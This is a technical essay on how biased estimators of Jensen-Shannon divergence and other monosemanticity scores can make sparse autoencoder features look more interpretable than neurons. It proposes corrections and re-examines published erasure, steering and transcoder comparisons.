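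We can test an estimator by choosing a cut-off that only 1% of a neuron's activations exceed and setting all the others to zero. The neuron then fires as rarely as a typical feature. This change cannot increase its true JSD, so if its score goes up, the estimator is biased or the score measures something other than JSD.

The 1% cut-off for unit B, the dense neuron in the earlier examples, is about 2.84. The table gives unit B's score before and after thresholding.

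| Score | All values | Only the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Separability, zeros kept, exact | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Separability, zeros dropped, exact | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Separability, zeros dropped, 64-bin histogram | 0.25 | about 0.5 |
| Information per firing, exact | 0.12 bits | 1.1 bits |

With zeros kept, thresholding removes about 91% of B's information, and the score correctly falls. With zeros dropped, the histogram wrongly doubles the score, because only about 68 values remain in each class other than sports, which creates upward bias. Information per firing also rises, but not because of bias. B's highest activations are more informative about the topic than its average activation, so after thresholding the measure covers a different set of texts.

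The single-concept rule fails completely. If we set all but the highest activation of any neuron to zero, it scores 1.

Fereidouni and colleagues did not report this test. It could be done without new data by thresholding all 2,304 neurons of Gemma-2-2B to match the features' firing rates and recomputing the average. If that average came close to the features' 0.650 on AG News, the published gap would be weak evidence about what SAEs learn.

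### Applying the inequality to a whole layer

An SAE computes its features from the activation vector, so the features together cannot carry more information about a concept than the neurons together, and the SAE can only redistribute that information among units.

Redistribution can still make a single feature far more informative than any neuron. Suppose one neuron's value is 10z + s and another's is 10z, where z is the same Gaussian noise in both and s is 1 for sports articles and 0 for others. The first neuron carries about 0.001 bits of information about whether an article is about sports, and the second carries none. A feature that fires when the first value minus the second exceeds 0.5 detects sports articles perfectly and carries 0.81 bits. Together, the two neurons already carried those 0.81 bits.

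A higher score for features than for neurons therefore does not violate the inequality. The thresholded-neuron test works because it compares a neuron with a thresholded version of itself. For the layer as a whole, the inequality also requires that features and neurons be measured on the same tokens. If we take each unit's highest value over an article, the pooled features are no longer a function of the pooled neurons, and the features together could carry more information than the neurons.

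### Estimating firing and magnitude separately

As shown earlier, the JSD is the sum of a firing term and a magnitude term, so one can estimate each with a method suited to it. DeDeo and colleagues give the same identity for two distributions, as a rule for splitting one category into finer ones.

Take a new feature, unit C, which fires on 600 sports articles and on 200 in each of the other three classes, out of 30,000 articles per class. Its firing rates are 2% for sports and 0.67% for the others, with an average of 1%. The firing term is

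h(0.01) − ¼[h(0.02) + 3h(0.0067)] = 0.0808 − 0.0787 = 0.0021 bits

where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. This takes only four counts, with no bins or kernels to choose. An unrelated feature would average about 0.00002 bits, so unit C's value is more than 100 times the noise floor.

To estimate the magnitude term, we pool the 1,200 positive activations, divide them into eight bins of 150, and compute the JSD between the classes, weighting each class by its share of the firings. We then multiply the result by the firing rate of 0.01. If unit C's magnitudes are unrelated to the topic, noise alone contributes about 0.00013 bits. With 64 bins, it would contribute 0.0011 bits, more than half the firing term.

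The same program works for neurons. A neuron that is never zero has a firing term of 0, and its magnitude term covers all its values. Sorting unit B's values into eight equally filled bins loses about 5% of its information. The noise is again 0.00013 bits, because the firing rate cancels out of the bias.

Only the sum of the two terms is comparable between features and neurons. The separate terms are useful for comparing features with each other and for showing whether a feature's score comes from when it fires or how strongly it fires.

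### Correcting the bias by formula or resampling

The simplest correction, Miller–Madow, adds the expected shortfall back to each estimated entropy, calculating that shortfall from a count of only the occupied bins. This subtracts the predicted bias from the JSD.

This correction works well when the bins are reasonably full. An unrelated feature with 300 active samples per class and 64 bins has a noise floor of about 0.25 if we drop the zeros, and the correction lowers it to about 0.06. With 19 active samples per class, only about 17 of the 64 bins are occupied in each class, so the correction is too small and lowers the floor only from 0.81 to 0.76. Counting all 64 bins instead of just the occupied ones makes the correction too large, and the average JSD becomes negative. Ince and colleagues describe a Bayesian procedure that estimates how many bins could have been occupied.

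They also describe quadratic extrapolation, which needs no count of bins. This method computes the information from all the data, from two halves and from four quarters, then fits I + a/N + b/N², where N is the number of samples, to estimate the limit I as N grows. A feature with 20 firings has about five in each quarter, which is too few for this formula to be accurate.

DeDeo and colleagues use the bootstrap. They draw new samples of the same size from the observed values, with replacement, and compute the JSD of each. The resampled JSDs are on average higher than the original one, for the same reason that the original is on average higher than the truth. Subtracting that rise gives

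corrected JSD = 2 × (original JSD) − (average resampled JSD)

They recommend the method when there are at least as many samples as bins. In their tests estimating entropy over 16 categories, the typical error was about a hundredth of a bit with only 16 samples.

But the bootstrap cannot correct for events missing from the sample. If a feature fires once, on a sports article, every resampled firing is also on a sports article. The average resampled JSD almost equals the original, so the correction is practically zero, and the feature keeps the full 2 bits per firing.

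### Subtracting a shuffled-label control

Subtracting the JSD computed with shuffled labels correctly gives zero for a single firing. One firing always appears to identify its topic, whichever label it receives, so the shuffled JSD equals the original.

The correction is applied by shuffling the labels repeatedly and subtracting the average shuffled JSD from the original JSD. Shuffling keeps everything else about the unit the same, including its firing rate, outliers and bins. The average shuffled JSD therefore measures the bias of the procedure as implemented, including steps that a paper does not mention.

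The subtraction has to come before the square root, because the true JSD and the JSD due to noise approximately add up to the measured JSD. For the feature with 1,200 active samples, noise raised a true score of 0.25 to about 0.35, and the shuffled score is 0.24. Subtracting the shuffled score from the measured score gives 0.11, while subtracting the JSDs and then taking the square root gives 0.25.

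About half of all unrelated units will have a slightly negative corrected JSD. DeDeo and colleagues note that corrected estimates of mutual information can also fall below zero. Replacing negative values with zero restores part of the bias, since only the positive errors remain. Taking the square root would then give an average of 0.03 for unrelated features with 1,200 active samples and 0.003 for neurons. It is better to average the JSDs over all units, including negative values, and take the square root, if at all, only after averaging.

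The shuffling control is exact only for units whose activations are unrelated to class. Unit A's JSD estimate has almost no bias, because three of its classes contain only zeros. Shuffling spreads its firings over all four classes, which creates a bias that the real data did not have. With zeros kept and 64 bins for the positive values, the correction removes about 6% of A's true JSD, compared with less than 1% with eight bins.

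Romano and colleagues go one step further and divide by the largest possible corrected value:

adjusted score = (estimate − shuffled average) / (maximum − shuffled average)

In the experiments, the adjustment made the average estimate nearly independent of sample size at every noise level tested, but it did not make rankings fair. Among samples of 20 to 100 points drawn from two unrelated variables, the smallest sample gave the strongest correlation too often, even after adjustment, because its estimates vary more. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shuffled estimates removed this bias for unrelated variables, but favoured larger samples when a real relationship existed. A list of the "most separable" units will have the same bias towards small samples, with many rarely firing features at the top.

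Ince and colleagues point out that the uncorrected estimate is better for detecting whether any relationship exists, because corrections add variance. To find out whether a feature responds to topics at all, one can compare its uncorrected score with its scores on shuffled data.

### Using equal numbers of active samples

If the bias depends on the number of samples, we can also equalise it by discarding data. For a feature with 300 active samples per class, we would draw 300 of a neuron's 30,000 values from each class. Unrelated features and neurons would then both score about 0.25, and the difference between them would average zero.

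The number of values has to match in every class, not just in total. Unit A with stray firings has a noise floor of about 0.65 when its zeros are dropped, while the noise floor is about 0.23 for a neuron with the same number of values spread evenly over the classes. Shade and Altmann similarly found that the bias of the JSD between two texts depends on both their lengths and the ratio of those lengths.

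Matching makes the biases equal but leaves both large, and it discards 99% of the neuron's data. The feature's score still describes only the texts on which the feature fires. Keeping the zeros avoids all these problems.

### Nearest-neighbour estimators

The guarantees for standard estimators of continuous distributions do not cover sparse features. Rubenstein and colleagues list the assumptions of several such estimators, which require the two densities, or their ratio, to stay between fixed positive limits, and Unit A meets neither condition.

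Nearest-neighbour methods avoid densities and bins by counting nearby data points. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, gives one for a discrete label and a continuous variable, such as a topic and an activation:

1. For activation i, find its k-th nearest neighbour among the activations with the same label, and note the distance.
2. Count how many activations with any label lie within that distance. Call this mᵢ.
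3. Compute Iᵢ = ψ(N) − ψ(N_c) + ψ(k) − ψ(mᵢ), where N is the total number of activations, N_c the number with the same label, and ψ the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm.
4. Average Iᵢ over all activations to get the mutual information in nats.

If few activations with other labels are nearby, mᵢ is close to k and the information is high. If the labels are thoroughly mixed, mᵢ is about k·N/N_c and the terms roughly cancel.

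Ross compared this nearest-neighbor estimator with histograms on simulated data. A small number of neighbors, such as k = 3, worked consistently, whereas the best histogram bin size depended on the unknown shape of the distribution. For two datasets of 10,000 points with the same label frequencies, the best bins held about 100 points in one and about 600 in the other. Ross also gives a version of the estimator that weights all labels equally, as the separability score does.

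This method works very well for dense neurons but fails on zeros. With k = 3, a zero's third neighbour is another zero at distance 0, so mᵢ counts every zero in the dataset. For an unrelated feature that fires on 1% of texts, mᵢ is 118,800 and each zero contributes about −9.4 nats, although mutual information cannot be negative.

Gao and colleagues solve this by checking for ties. If the k-th neighbour is at distance zero, their estimator replaces k with the number of points that have exactly the same value and label. Each zero from unit A on a sports article then contributes ln(0.96/0.99), the log of the share of zeros among sports articles divided by the share among all articles. The plug-in estimator would give the same value. Gao's estimator still uses nearest neighbours for continuous values, and the user does not need to specify which units are features.

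The estimate provably converges to the true value as the sample grows, provided that k also grows, but more slowly. In a test that mixed discrete and continuous data, this estimator was the only one of five whose error kept shrinking with more data. The others included histograms and the common practice of adding a little random noise to break ties. This estimator also did best when 15% of the values were replaced with zeros. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) extends this work to mutual information conditional on a third variable.

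The published formula has two weaknesses when applied to SAE features, which are much sparser than those test data. The first is that with k = 3, each of unit A's firings would contribute 1.3 bits instead of 2, though this error shrinks as k grows (1.9 bits for k = 30). The second is more serious. If a feature fires three times or fewer in a class, the third-nearest neighbour of each of those firings is a zero. The distance to it is positive, so k stays at 3, but the count of nearby activations includes all the zeros. Each such firing therefore contributes about −9.4 nats, when the correct value is at most 1.4.

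We can avoid both problems by computing the firing term from counts and applying Ross's estimator only to the positive activations. The estimator's standard version weights each class by its number of values, as the magnitude term requires. If a class has k or fewer firings, there is too little data to measure magnitude differences, so we can use only the firing term.

### Held-out classifiers

Another approach is to train a classifier on half of the articles to predict the topic from a single activation. For each held-out article, we take the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct topic. We then average these logarithms and add log₂ k, where k is now the number of topics. If the topics are equally common, the result estimates the information in bits.

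Unlike the plug-in JSD, this estimate is never higher than the true JSD on average, because a classifier cannot on average predict better than the true probabilities allow. An unrelated unit's estimate therefore averages zero or slightly less, even if the unit fires only a few times.

The shortfall depends on the classifier. One that distinguishes only "zero" from "firing" would lose about 0.00007 bits of unit C's 0.0021. One with 64 bins for positive values has to learn about 30 times as many probabilities from the same data, and would lose roughly 0.002 bits, nearly all of unit C's information. A low score from a flexible classifier can therefore mean either that the unit is uninformative or that it fires too rarely for the classifier to learn from. Pulling the predictions for rare activations towards equal probabilities reduces the loss.

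Accuracy is a poor substitute for the logarithms because it can miss information that a unit carries. If the task is to say whether an article is about sports, and 25% of articles are, always answering "no" is right 75% of the time. Half of unit C's firings are on sports articles, so when it fires, "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right. Using unit C therefore leaves accuracy at 75%, even though its firing doubles the probability that the article is about sports.

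### Information per input and per firing

Unit C carries 0.0021 bits per input. Half of its firings are on sports articles and a sixth are on each other topic, so seeing it fire reduces the uncertainty about the topic from 2 bits to 1.79. A firing therefore carries 0.21 bits. Multiplying this by the firing rate of 0.01 gives almost all of the 0.0021 bits per input.

| Unit | Firing rate | Bits per input | Bits per firing |
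|---|---|---|---|
| A: fires only on sports | 1% | 0.020 | 2.0 |
| C: half of its firings on sports | 1% | 0.0021 | 0.21 |
| B: dense neuron | 100% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| B, top 1% only | 1% | 0.011 | 1.1 |

Either number can be misleading on its own. A feature that fired on 0.1% of articles, all of them about sports, would carry 0.0020 bits per input, almost the same as unit C. But its firings would identify the topic with certainty, while unit C's firings leave it very uncertain. A feature that fired on a single article would have 2 bits per firing, the same as unit A, but would not help identify the topics of the other 119,999.

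Comparing features with neurons on information per firing requires equal firing rates, as the thresholded-neuron test showed. Unit C appears more informative than unit B, at 0.21 bits per firing against 0.12, but B's strongest 1% of activations carry 1.1 bits each. Unit A is more specific than either. If a neuron's lowest activations are the informative ones, the cut-off should be at the bottom of its range. We should use separate data to choose which end of the range to use.

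Some might prefer to divide a unit's JSD by the largest value possible at its firing rate, because a low firing rate caps the JSD and makes perfect but rare features look poor. For k concepts and an average firing rate r̄ of up to 1/k, the maximum is h(r̄) − h(kr̄)/k. Unit C reaches 10% of its maximum of 0.0202 bits, while unit A reaches 100% of its own.

For sparse units, however, the ratio of the JSD to its maximum is nearly the same as information per firing divided by log₂ k, and it has the same weaknesses. Thresholding unit B raises the ratio from 6% to 54%. The ratio also magnifies noise. An unrelated feature that fires 20 times averages 5% of its maximum before correction, or 0.23 after taking the square root. If we use the ratio, we should first subtract the shuffled average from both the JSD and the maximum, as in Romano and colleagues' formula. For a feature that fires once, this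 gives zero divided by zero, which is reasonable because one firing cannot show whether a feature is specific.

### A procedure

The following steps combine the methods that treat features and neurons alike.

1. Record the activations of both kinds of unit on the same tokens of the same documents, and keep track of which document each token comes from.
2. Decide which units to include before computing any scores. Give features that never fire 0 bits per input.
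3. For each unit, count the zeros and non-zero values in each class and compute the firing term.
4. Pool the unit's non-zero values, divide them into about eight equally filled bins, and compute the magnitude term. Use the same program for neurons.
5. Shuffle the labels between documents, so that all tokens of a document keep a common label, and repeat steps 3 and 4. Romano and colleagues found 30 shuffles sufficient. Subtract the average from each unit's JSD and keep negative results.
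6. Average the corrected JSDs over the features and over the neurons. This gives information per input.
7. Divide the sum of the features' corrected JSDs by the sum of their firing rates. This gives information per firing, with frequent features counting for more, and very rare ones cannot distort it.
8. Threshold the neurons so that their firing rates match the features', and repeat steps 3 to 7. Compare the features' information per firing only with these thresholded neurons. If thresholding raises a neuron's information per input by more than chance, look for an error in the program.
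9. Run the program on simulated units with known JSDs, including some that fire only 10 or 20 times.
10. Draw documents at random with replacement, taking all the tokens of each one, until there are as many as in the original dataset. Recompute the difference between features and neurons, and repeat this about 1,000 times. The spread of the differences gives a confidence interval.

In the last step, features and neurons should use the same resampled documents, because an unusual set of articles affects both. Resampling adds more noise, so the resampled scores will be somewhat too high. The interval should therefore be centred on the corrected estimate and use the spread of the resampled scores around their own average.

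Resampling tokens instead of documents would make the interval too narrow. DeDeo and colleagues saw how much documents can differ when they predicted verdicts from the words of London criminal trials. Drawing more words made the predictions better when the words came from all trials with the same verdict, but worse when they came from a single trial.

If unit C's 1,200 firings come from 1,200 different articles, its 95% interval is about 0.0016 to 0.0026 bits per input, or 0.16 to 0.25 bits per firing. If they instead come from 30 articles, with 40 tokens from each, and tokens from the same article have a correlation of 0.1, the interval is more than twice as wide.

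## Do sparse features still come out ahead on other tests?

Some comparisons of features and neurons do not use a separability score. Fereidouni and colleagues used both kinds of unit to erase single concepts from a model. Other researchers have tested how well people or language models can explain units, how well single units detect a concept, and how many units it takes to reproduce a behaviour. Most of these tests need no bins or kernels, but sparsity can still favour one kind of unit in other ways.

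### Erasing a concept

In the erasure experiments, the model labels each example with its concept, such as the topic of a news article. An intervention then weakens some neurons or SAE features to make the model fail on one target concept while it still recognises the others. The main score is the drop in accuracy on the target minus the average drop on the other concepts. A second score uses the model's confidence instead of accuracy.

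Fereidouni and colleagues tried five methods with four SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and five datasets, which gives 20 comparisons between an SAE and the neurons for each method on each score.

| Method | What it does | SAE wins on accuracy | SAE wins on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURA | Shrinks each unit by a factor based on its AUROC for the concept | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Posterior-based | Shrinks an activation more if it probably came from the concept | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
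| Adaptive dampening | Shrinks activations according to their distance from the concept's mean | 17 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Range masking | Suppresses activations within 2.5 standard deviations of that mean | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Full masking | Sets the concept's most active units to zero | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

SAEs did better than neurons in all 40 comparisons using AURA, 38 using the posterior-based method and 19 using full masking. The AURA result is the best evidence for features because AURA uses only the order of a unit's activations and requires no density estimate. On named entities, for example, AURA lowered accuracy on the target concept by 0.07 with neurons and by 0.55 with the 65k SAE (L0 of 93). In both cases, accuracy on the other concepts fell by about 0.03 to 0.04.

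The posterior-based results are harder to interpret because the intervention was much weaker on neurons. On AG News, intervening on neurons lowered accuracy by 0.356 on the target topic and 0.008 on the others. With the same 65k SAE, the drops were 0.624 and 0.022. The SAE scores higher because it removed more of the target, but its side effects were larger relative to the main effect (3.5% against 2.2%). By this ratio, the SAE was more precise than the neurons on three datasets and less precise on two. Comparing interventions of equal strength would show whether neurons or SAE features allow more selective erasure.

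Sparsity also matters because all five methods push activations towards zero, which is a feature's normal value when its concept is absent. For a neuron like 593, whose activations range from about 120 to 240, zero is far outside the normal range, and even halving an activation usually produces a value that the rest of the model never otherwise receives. This may be why full masking raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 11 to 24 points with neurons but only 2 to 5 with the 65k SAE. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem in their main tests by setting units to their average value instead of zero. Shrinking neurons towards their averages would make the erasure comparison fairer.

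In these experiments, Fereidouni and colleagues also excluded features that fired on fewer than 10% of a concept's inputs. The erasure results therefore cover each SAE's most frequently active features, while the separability score apparently averages over all its features.

On the distilled DeepSeek model, the SAE again beat the neurons in all ten comparisons using AURA and in nine of ten using the posterior-based method. But it raised perplexity more than the neurons did for every method and dataset. With the posterior-based method on parts of speech, perplexity rose by 7.1 with the SAE and 0.3 with neurons. If the SAE came from the base Llama model, this mismatch may partly explain the larger increases.

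*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, includes a similar test. It removes the features most relevant to one class and measures how much more this harms a classifier for that class than classifiers for the others. SAEs trained on a real language model generally scored higher on the benchmarks than SAEs trained on a random one, but not on this test. Karvonen and colleagues caution that the classifiers for the random model were less accurate to begin with. They designed most of their metrics to compare SAEs on the same model, so scores for different kinds of representation may not be comparable.

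### Does separability predict erasure?

Fereidouni and colleagues report a correlation of 0.771 between the separability score and the accuracy-based erasure score, averaged over the four methods other than full masking. They conclude that separability reliably predicts how selectively one can erase a concept. The correlation uses 35 points, seven (two base models and five SAEs) for each of five datasets.

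Some of this correlation arises because SAEs score higher than neurons on both measures. Without the base models, the correlation across the remaining 25 points in the published tables is 0.56.

Differences between datasets also contribute to the correlation. With the Gemma SAEs, no method lowered target accuracy by more than 0.42 on Emotions or DBpedia, whereas some lowered it by 0.67 or more on AG News. The model probably started out less accurate on Emotions and DBpedia, which limits how far its accuracy can fall. Emotions also has the lowest separability scores of the five datasets. Pairing low separability with small drops in accuracy produces a positive correlation even if the more separable SAEs are no better for erasure within each dataset.

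One can check this by comparing the four Gemma SAEs on each dataset separately. The table gives their erasure scores with the posterior-based method and the correlation between those scores and separability.

| Dataset | 65k, L0 93 | 65k, L0 197 | 16k, L0 116 | 16k, L0 285 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS | 0.302 | 0.350 | 0.216 | 0.382 | −0.51 |
| AG News | 0.601 | 0.615 | 0.582 | 0.628 | −0.67 |
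| Emotions | 0.231 | 0.247 | 0.265 | 0.212 | 0.47 |
| DBpedia | 0.399 | 0.362 | 0.312 | 0.274 | 0.96 |
| NER | 0.507 | 0.530 | 0.377 | 0.423 | 0.13 |

Over all 20 points, the correlation is 0.60, but it falls to 0.02 after subtracting each dataset's average from both measures. The same calculation for AURA gives a correlation of 0.26. On POS and AG News, the SAE with the lowest separability score was the best at erasing concepts.

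However, four points per dataset are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If two unrelated quantities are normally distributed, a correlation computed from four points is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so it must be beyond ±0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Only DBpedia's correlation meets that threshold, and the chance of at least one of five datasets doing so by luck is about one in five. Even the combined correlation of 0.02 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.5. The published data therefore do not rule out a moderate relation between separability and erasure among SAEs, but the correlation of 0.771 is not good evidence for one.

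### Other monosemanticity scores

Three other scores measure monosemanticity without the JSD, and each depends on sparsity in its own way.

Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), measured whether the images that activate a unit resemble each other. They first rescale the unit's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. If aₙ is the rescaled activation on image n, and sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m according to a separate vision model, the Monosemanticity Score is

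MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. The score is thus an average similarity that gives more weight to pairs on which the unit is strongly active.

As a check on the score, people compared two sets of images and chose the one more focused on a single concept. Across 1,000 questions with three answers each, the majority agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement rose from 57% when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

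In every tested layer of the vision-language model CLIP, the highest-scoring neuron scored 0.01, while the highest-scoring SAE feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00. Width does not fully explain the gap, because in an SAE with as many features as the layer had neurons, about 90% of the features still scored higher than the neurons.

But the score is close to zero for almost any dense unit, because the rescaling gives even irrelevant images a substantial weight. Suppose 500 of 50,000 images show parrots, any two parrot images have a similarity of 0.8, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. A feature that fires only on parrots scores 0.8. A neuron whose activation averages 5 for parrots and 0 for other images, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, distinguishes parrots almost perfectly. After rescaling, a typical parrot image has a value of about 0.75 and a typical other image about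 0.34. The other images are 99 times as common, so they receive nearly all the weight, and the neuron scores about 0.0004.

Setting this neuron's activations below 3.5 to zero raises its score to about 0.77, so the score fails the thresholded-neuron test. The 0.01 for CLIP's neurons could mean that they are polysemantic or just dense. The user study doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because people's judgements of sets of images don't show how the score treats the thousands of weaker activations outside those sets.

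The score also has a weakness similar to that of the single-concept rule. If a feature fires on only two images, its score is the similarity between those two, so two near-identical photographs give a score close to 1. Wide SAEs are more likely to have such features, and the best score was 1.00 in all of the widest SAEs, which have 64 times as many features as CLIP's layer has neurons.

The Tversky score of Filus and Pokuciński has the opposite bias. For two images that activate the same feature, it divides the number of features active on both by the number active on at least one. If units are active independently, each with probability p, the average result is about

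p / (2 − p)

Units active 1% of the time would score 0.005 by chance. Filus and Pokuciński count a unit as active when it exceeds its own average. Gaussian neurons do so half the time, so they would score about 0.33 even if they were unrelated to anything in the images. One of the SAEs that Filus and Pokuciński tested averaged 0.084. They did not score any neurons, and a direct comparison would need to correct for chance.

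One test measured whether SAEs with higher scores are better for removing concepts. It set the features most relevant to each class of images to zero and measured how much a classifier's accuracy on that class dropped. Across 18 SAEs per model, the drop after removing one feature had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.84 with the average Tversky score and 0.72 to 0.88 with the Monosemanticity Score. But SAEs with only ten active features per image tended to have both higher Tversky scores and larger drops. Removing one of ten active features deletes more of the representation than removing one of 64, so sparsity may explain part of the correlation.

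Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, use labelled concepts and a classifier. Their Feature Monosemanticity Score combines three quantities: the accuracy of the best single feature at detecting a concept, the loss in accuracy when that feature is unavailable, and the gain from adding further features. If acc₀ is the best feature's accuracy and acc₁ the accuracy of the best remaining feature, the score for one concept is

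acc₀ × ½ [2(acc₀ − acc₁) + (1 − average gain from more features)]

A perfect detector with no substitute scores 1. With two equally common classes, a representation that contains no information about the concept still scores 0.25. Its accuracy is 0.5, and this doesn't fall when a feature is removed or improve when features are added. The lack of improvement from adding features raises its score. Ordinary SAEs averaged 0.27 over three kinds of concept (toxicity, writing style and private attributes). Härle and colleagues trained SAEs with concept labels to reserve one feature for each concept, and these averaged 0.52. Their project page gives no score for neurons.

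This score also limits sparse features, because a feature that fires on a share r of a concept's texts, and never elsewhere, has an accuracy of only (1 + r)/2 when the classes are balanced. Neurons have a different disadvantage, because removing the best one has little effect if the information about a concept is spread over many neurons.

### Interpretability and steering

Features might be easier to interpret than neurons without being more useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, studied this question in SAEs alone. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five designs and L0 values from about 50 to 820. They measured interpretability by how well a language model's description of a feature predicted when the feature would fire. To measure usefulness, they added a feature's direction to the model's activations while it wrote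 an answer, then had a judge model rate whether the answer contained the intended concept, followed the instructions and read fluently.

More interpretable SAEs were somewhat better for steering. Kendall's rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time.

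Sparsity accounts for some of this relation. Among SAEs with similar L0, the average rank correlation was only 0.17, with an interval that includes zero. The correlations ranged from 0.54 at an L0 of about 50 to −0.22 at about 520. Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's next-token probabilities when amplified. Steering improved considerably, but its correlation with interpretability fell to about zero.

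### Comparing features with sparse neurons

Earlier studies found that features scored higher than neurons on automated explanation. The test counts each text as either activating a unit or not. This is straightforward for a feature, but for a dense neuron the result depends on the activation threshold.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, dealt with this by making the neurons sparse. They split each MLP neuron by sign, then kept only the layer's strongest activations for each token (they recommend about 64) and set the rest to zero. They compared these neurons with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but use their sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

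The results depended on the test:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Detecting concepts with few units | Neurons matched or beat all eight transcoders |
| Telling units apart by their strongest activations | About equal |
| The same, over the full range of activations | Transcoders better |
| Detecting specific two-word phrases | Transcoders better |
| Preserving the model's predictions | Neurons better, after a small trained correction |
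| Reconstructing the layer's output | Transcoders better |

The second and third rows suggest that a neuron's strongest activations often have one meaning while its weaker ones are more mixed. Tests that use only top examples would miss this difference.

The two-word phrases show how misleading detection scores can be. Over 1,500 phrases, the best neurons had a nearly perfect average AUROC of 0.988. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at the text that most strongly activated each chosen unit, the transcoder feature fired on the target phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none. Transcoders clearly had units for these rare phrases that the neurons lacked. An AUROC of 0.988 still means that a random token without the phrase has a higher activation than one with it 1.2% of the time. If a phrase occurs once in 100,000 tokens, about 1,200 other tokens would rank above it.

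Neither SAE features nor neurons come out ahead on circuit size. In Arora and colleagues' test of verb agreement, the lead of SAE features over MLP neurons disappeared with a better method of estimating each unit's effect. The test gave SAEs one advantage, because a circuit of features could include as an extra unit the SAE's reconstruction error, which contains everything the features miss.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6% of the transcoder's features in the smallest model and 37% in the largest. Neuron features fire more often than other features, so they accounted for 58% and 83% of all feature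 activations in those two models, respectively.

In one layer of the 4-billion-parameter model, a typical neuron feature fired in only about a third of the contexts where its neuron fired. A neuron's activation predicted very accurately when its feature would fire, with a median AUROC of at least 0.977. If such a feature had a much higher separability score than its neuron, most of the difference would probably come from the threshold. These results are for transcoders of MLP layers, but the residual-stream SAEs in the separability comparison may contain fewer near-copies of single neurons.
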